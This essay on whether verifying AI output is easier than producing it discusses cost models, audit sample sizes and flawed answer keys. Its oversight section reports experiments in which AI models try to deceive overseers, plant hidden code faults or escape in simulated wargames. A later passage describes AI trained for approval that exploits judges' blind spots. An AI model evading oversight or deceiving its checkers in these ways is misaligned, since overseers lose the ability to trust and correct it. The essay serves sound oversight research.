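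The AI researcher Jason Wei predicted in 2025 that AI will master tasks in proportion to how easy they are to check. Developers train AI systems partly by trial and error, so they need to know which attempts succeeded. A good set of tests lets them check thousands of programs in an hour, but they would have to wait a year or more to learn whether a plan for a clinic worked.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in 2022 that checking work isn't easier than doing it in general, because flaws can be where the checker doesn't look. Suppose a builder leaves the insulation out of one wall of a house. The builder knows which wall, but a buyer would have to open every wall to find out.

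Leike and Wentworth could both be right about this house. A buyer can check it in an hour-long tour, far less time than the months it took to build, but the tour won't reveal the missing insulation. Much of the dispute is about what share of flaws a quick check catches, and how much time and expertise a more thorough one would take.

In the recorded talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike and the audience discuss exceptions to the principle that checking work is easier than doing it. For example, encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. Leike answers that the principle only has to hold for the work people care about, and that it does hold for academic research.

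The timings in earlier sections don't support a general rule about how long checking takes compared with doing the work. Grading office work took about a quarter as long as doing it, but carrying out a research idea took about 19 times as long as writing it up. Leike also left open how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world, such as whether someone who isn't allowed to run a program would find it easier to judge than to write.

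### What P and NP can show

People often defend Leike's view with an analogy to P and NP, two classes of problems in computer science. A computer can solve any problem in P in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. For problems in NP, every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in a time that also grows only moderately.

Suppose the courier firm asks whether any round trip through its twenty stops is shorter than 200 kilometres. If one exists, the route is the certificate, and anyone can check it by adding up twenty distances. Finding such a route may be much harder, because there are about 60 million billion possible round trips, though good software avoids trying most of them. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their certificates can be checked quickly.

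The analogy shows that checking can be far easier than doing, but not that it usually is, because NP is defined to include only problems with such certificates. If the firm instead wants to confirm that no round trip is shorter than 200 kilometres, no known type of certificate is always short. For some questions, checking is harder than doing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it will stop.

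Most work has no certificate, meaning a short proof that it is good, because nobody can write down a precise condition that a good legal memo or clinic plan must meet. The analogy is more useful as advice on what to request from an AI. Cunningham suggests asking for both an answer and a way to verify it.

### Two cost curves

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the future of work as a race between two costs. In simplified form, their equations are:

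cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience

Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating a task but doesn't change the cost of verifying the result. A firm has an AI do a task when automating it costs less than a person's wage, but can afford to verify the result only when the cost of verification is within its budget. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks become cheap enough to automate while remaining too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues use the term "measurability gap" for the difference between the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply and the share that people can afford to verify.

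The equation's cost to verify is broader than the checking cost used so far. An expert who approves an investment may need only an hour to read the proposal but remains responsible for the outcome for years. The equation counts those years as part of the cost, so the cost to verify long-term plans looks especially high.

Hiring more experienced experts may not make checking cheaper. If an expert with twice the experience checks twice as fast but earns 2.8 times as much per hour, each check costs 1.4 times as much.

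Experts could also become scarcer, because people learn to judge work partly by doing it. In the model's basic version, the long-run stock of experience is proportional to the time people spend practising. If AI took over half of that practice and nothing replaced it, experience would eventually halve, and the cost to verify would double if wages stayed the same. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by around 16%. This fits the argument, but it doesn't show that firms are running short of people who can check work.

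The widening gap is mostly an assumption of the model. Catalini and colleagues put computing power in the first equation and human time in the second, and measured neither curve. So their conclusion depends on whether computing power can also reduce the human time that checking takes.

### Whether machines can do the checking

Cunningham expects AI checkers to help most where checking now takes a lot of human time or expertise, and predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing that several AI models have confirmed their facts and logic. Cunningham also suspects that AI may be relatively better at refereeing papers than at writing them.

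Catalini and colleagues agree that AI checking is cheap, and in one version of their model the cost to verify falls as computing power grows. But they object that the checker may miss the same kinds of errors as the author. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error and an AI checker catches nine in ten of those, so 1% of drafts go out with an error. A second, independent checker would reduce this to 0.1%. But if both checkers always miss the same half of the errors and each catches nine in ten of the rest, 5.5% of drafts go out with an error after one check and 5.05% after two. Adding more checkers of the same kind can't bring the rate below 5%.

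AI checkers can also look better in tests than they are. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), eight AI models looked for errors in 237 step-by-step solutions to physics questions. Their average accuracy, weighting flawed and sound solutions equally, was 64% when they saw only the solution and 80% when they also had the correct answer. The answer helped them with solutions that ended in a wrong result. It didn't detectably help them find faulty reasoning that led to a correct result, though there were only 24 such cases.

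Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the models false answer keys. When the key matched a solution's wrong result, the share of flawed solutions the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points. When the key contradicted a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points. In 83% of these new false alarms, the model blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, where there was no error. At work there is usually no answer key, so the models' accuracy without one is the better guide to how much human checking they could replace.

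The kernel of a proof assistant doesn't have this weakness, because it applies fixed rules and has no answer to copy. When people can state exactly what they want, formal methods make checking much less dependent on human time. Liang acknowledges that tests and formal proofs can keep the effort of checking from growing with the length of the work. People still have to specify whatever the AI can't infer.

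Without such methods, human effort in Liang's model grows in proportion to the size of the task, and better AI lowers only the effort per step, though that reduction can be large. If each step is 99% reliable and a person wants at least an 80% chance that no step has failed since the last check, a task of 1,000 steps needs about 45 checks. At 99.9% reliability, it needs about four. But each check then covers ten times as many steps, so the person saves time only if they don't have to read them all. If people then give AI tasks that are ten times as long, the number of checks returns to about 45.

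### When the overseer is weaker than the system

Checks could also become less effective as the gap in ability between an AI and its checker grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this gap using four games in which one AI tries to deceive or escape and another tries to stop it. The paper measured skill with Elo ratings, a chess system that uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict each player's chance of winning. A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of the time, and one rated 800 points below wins about 1%.

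Each model had a general rating, based on public votes comparing chatbots, and separate ratings as overseer and as opponent in each game. This let Engels and colleagues estimate how much general ability helps each side.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters don't |
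| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% | Both sides improve, overseers faster |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | Opponents improve much faster than overseers |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% | Overseers improve, opponents hardly do |

The success rates generally fall as the gap widens. They already include the benefit of a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Engels and colleagues chose the number of checks that gave the best chance of success. Every check has to succeed, so five checks that each succeed 90% of the time would give a 59% chance of success overall.

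Debate scores highest in the table, at 51.7%, partly because a judge who guesses is right half of the time. In the other games, players who act at random almost never win.

Stronger models won more often on code because more of their hidden faults worked, not because the faults were harder to spot, so the result is less alarming than it looks. But these were simple faults in short programs, and many would have been obvious to a person.

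All the players were AI models from 2025 or earlier, instructed to deceive or oversee, so the percentages don't predict how well people will supervise future systems. The experiment also didn't vary how long an overseer could spend, so it can't show how much extra time would make up for a gap in ability. Its most useful finding is that the gap matters more in some tasks than in others. Oversight is easier to sustain where extra ability helps the overseer more than the opponent.

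### The price of leaving work unchecked

If people can't check everything, they can check a sample and stop once the AI has proved reliable enough. Catalini and colleagues think sampling is inevitable, because firms can add AI agents much faster than they can add experts. The human time needed then depends on how large the sample has to be.

In the search model's example with *k* at 5 minutes, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. A firm can't see that rate directly, so it has to audit drafts. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen drafts are all sound is

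chance of a clean sample = (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 0.85% (0.847% before rounding), this chance falls below 5% when *n* reaches 352. Lijo calculates that after 352 clean drafts in a row, the firm can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. The table applies the same sample size to other types of output, using times from earlier sections.

| Output | Time per check | Time for 352 checks |
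|---|---|---|
| Images, for visible defects | 10 seconds | About 1 hour |
| Answers to factual questions | 34 minutes | About 200 hours |
| Short programs | 50 minutes | About 290 hours |
| Office documents | 109 minutes | About 640 hours |
| Proofs written for people | 40 hours (assumed) | About 14,000 hours |
| Research plans, by carrying them out | 100 hours | About 35,000 hours |

The audit of office documents would take one person 16 weeks, and the audit of research plans would take nearly 20 working years. The target is unrealistic for research, where many good ideas fail. A funder that could accept a 10% failure rate would need only 29 successes in a row, but testing 29 plans would still take 2,900 hours.

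Someone who uses the AI often enough can spread the time an audit takes over many outputs. A 640-hour audit that covers a million similar documents adds about two seconds of human time to each. An audit may therefore be practical for a large developer but not for a small firm.

However, 352 drafts is the smallest sample that could be enough. Even if the AI's error rate were only 0.2%, much better than the firm requires, a sample of that size would contain at least one error about half the time. With exactly one error in the sample, the firm would need about 560 drafts to make the same claim.

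The calculation also assumes that the auditor catches every error. Medical reviewers caught about 30% of the major errors that editors had planted in papers. If the auditors do no better, finding no errors in 352 drafts shows only that the error rate is below about 2.8%, and showing that it is below 0.85% takes nearly 1,200 drafts. The firm would also have to know the auditors' detection rate, which it can learn only by planting errors. An auditor who wrongly rejects 5% of sound drafts will almost never pass 352 in a row, so someone also has to review each rejection.

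Finally, the result applies only to the kind of task in the sample. A firm that audits memos on domestic contracts learns little about how the AI handles foreign ones. A new version of the AI may also make different errors. Repeating the office audit for a new version every three months would take 2,560 hours a year, more than one person's full-time work.

### When the experts are wrong

An audit needs reference answers, which usually come from experts. As AI improves, the experts' answers may contain more errors than the AI's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each contributed by an expert who also supplied the answer. A leading expert would typically need about a day or less for each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right at an average cost of under $3.

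Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then consulted the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, Astra's answers proved right in every such case.

This will happen more often as AI improves. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong. If the AI gets 30% of the questions wrong, it is right in only about 10% of the cases where it disagrees with the key. If it gets 2% wrong, it is right in about 71% of those cases. The expert is then more likely than the AI to be wrong when they disagree, even though the key is as accurate as before.

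Other audits have found many such errors. Yeadon and colleagues checked 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known AI test, and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 308 apparent failures on six physics tests. Only 19 were errors by the AI. In 194 cases the question or the official answer was faulty, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. One automatic grader, for example, gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the official answer was written in the equivalent form √6*P*/18.

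The physicists concentrated on questions where graders had marked every attempt wrong. These are the most likely to have a faulty answer key, so the figures overstate how often keys are wrong in general. Suitable checkers were also scarce, and for one test Ansari and colleagues could find experts for only 56 of the 70 problems.

AI can help find errors, but people still have to check its findings. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an AI auditor flagged 279 of 1,047 official answers to medical calculations as likely errors. *From Small to Large* (2026) looked at 94 medical questions on which none of twelve models matched the official answer, but at least eight gave the same alternative. In 59 cases, an AI auditor and an AI reviewer both found fault with the official answer or the question. Clinicians still have to review those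 findings because the AI auditors may make the same mistakes as the models.

The physics experts were still useful checkers even though the AI had outperformed them. Once they saw where they disagreed with the AI, they could recognise their own mistakes, which supports Leike's view that judging is easier than producing. But they found those disagreements by working out their own answers first, and each problem had a definite result to compare. When nobody has solved a problem independently, checkers have no other answer to compare with the AI's.

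*TheoPhysEval* also fits Wei's prediction. The agents excelled at calculations with checkable answers, but Chandra and colleagues judged them much worse at choosing problems worth solving. The physicists based this judgement on their own experience and conversations, not on a measurement.

### Alignment research as work to check

Alignment research requires both easy and difficult checks, often for a single paper. For example, another team could rerun the four games in the study by Engels and colleagues and recalculate the ratings fairly quickly. It is much harder to establish whether success in those games would carry over to supervising a system far more capable than people, since nobody has such a system to test.

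The philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses on this difference in a 2025 talk, published as *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. He is more optimistic about automating the parts of alignment research that are easier to evaluate, especially experiments. He hopes the results will help people evaluate the more conceptual parts. For instance, AI could run many experiments on ways to detect deception, and people could then use the best method when an AI presents an argument they can't fully judge.

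The plan depends on whether those methods work on more capable systems. A detector that catches every deception planted by researchers may miss one that such a system devises itself. Tests on planted deceptions take little human time, but they don't establish whether the detector would catch the system's own.

One reason to think people can judge alignment proposals is that if evaluating them were no easier than producing them, human researchers couldn't convince one another to adopt good ones. However, human researchers are usually trying to solve the problem, and colleagues can consider their record on other problems. An AI trained to win approval may instead produce proposals with exactly the flaws its judges overlook, just as training on human feedback has made wrong answers more convincing.

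Leike aims to align one system capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can, which is a more modest goal than solving the whole problem. People would then have fewer judgements to make that take a lot of time and expertise, but they would still have to decide whether to trust that first system before relying on its research.
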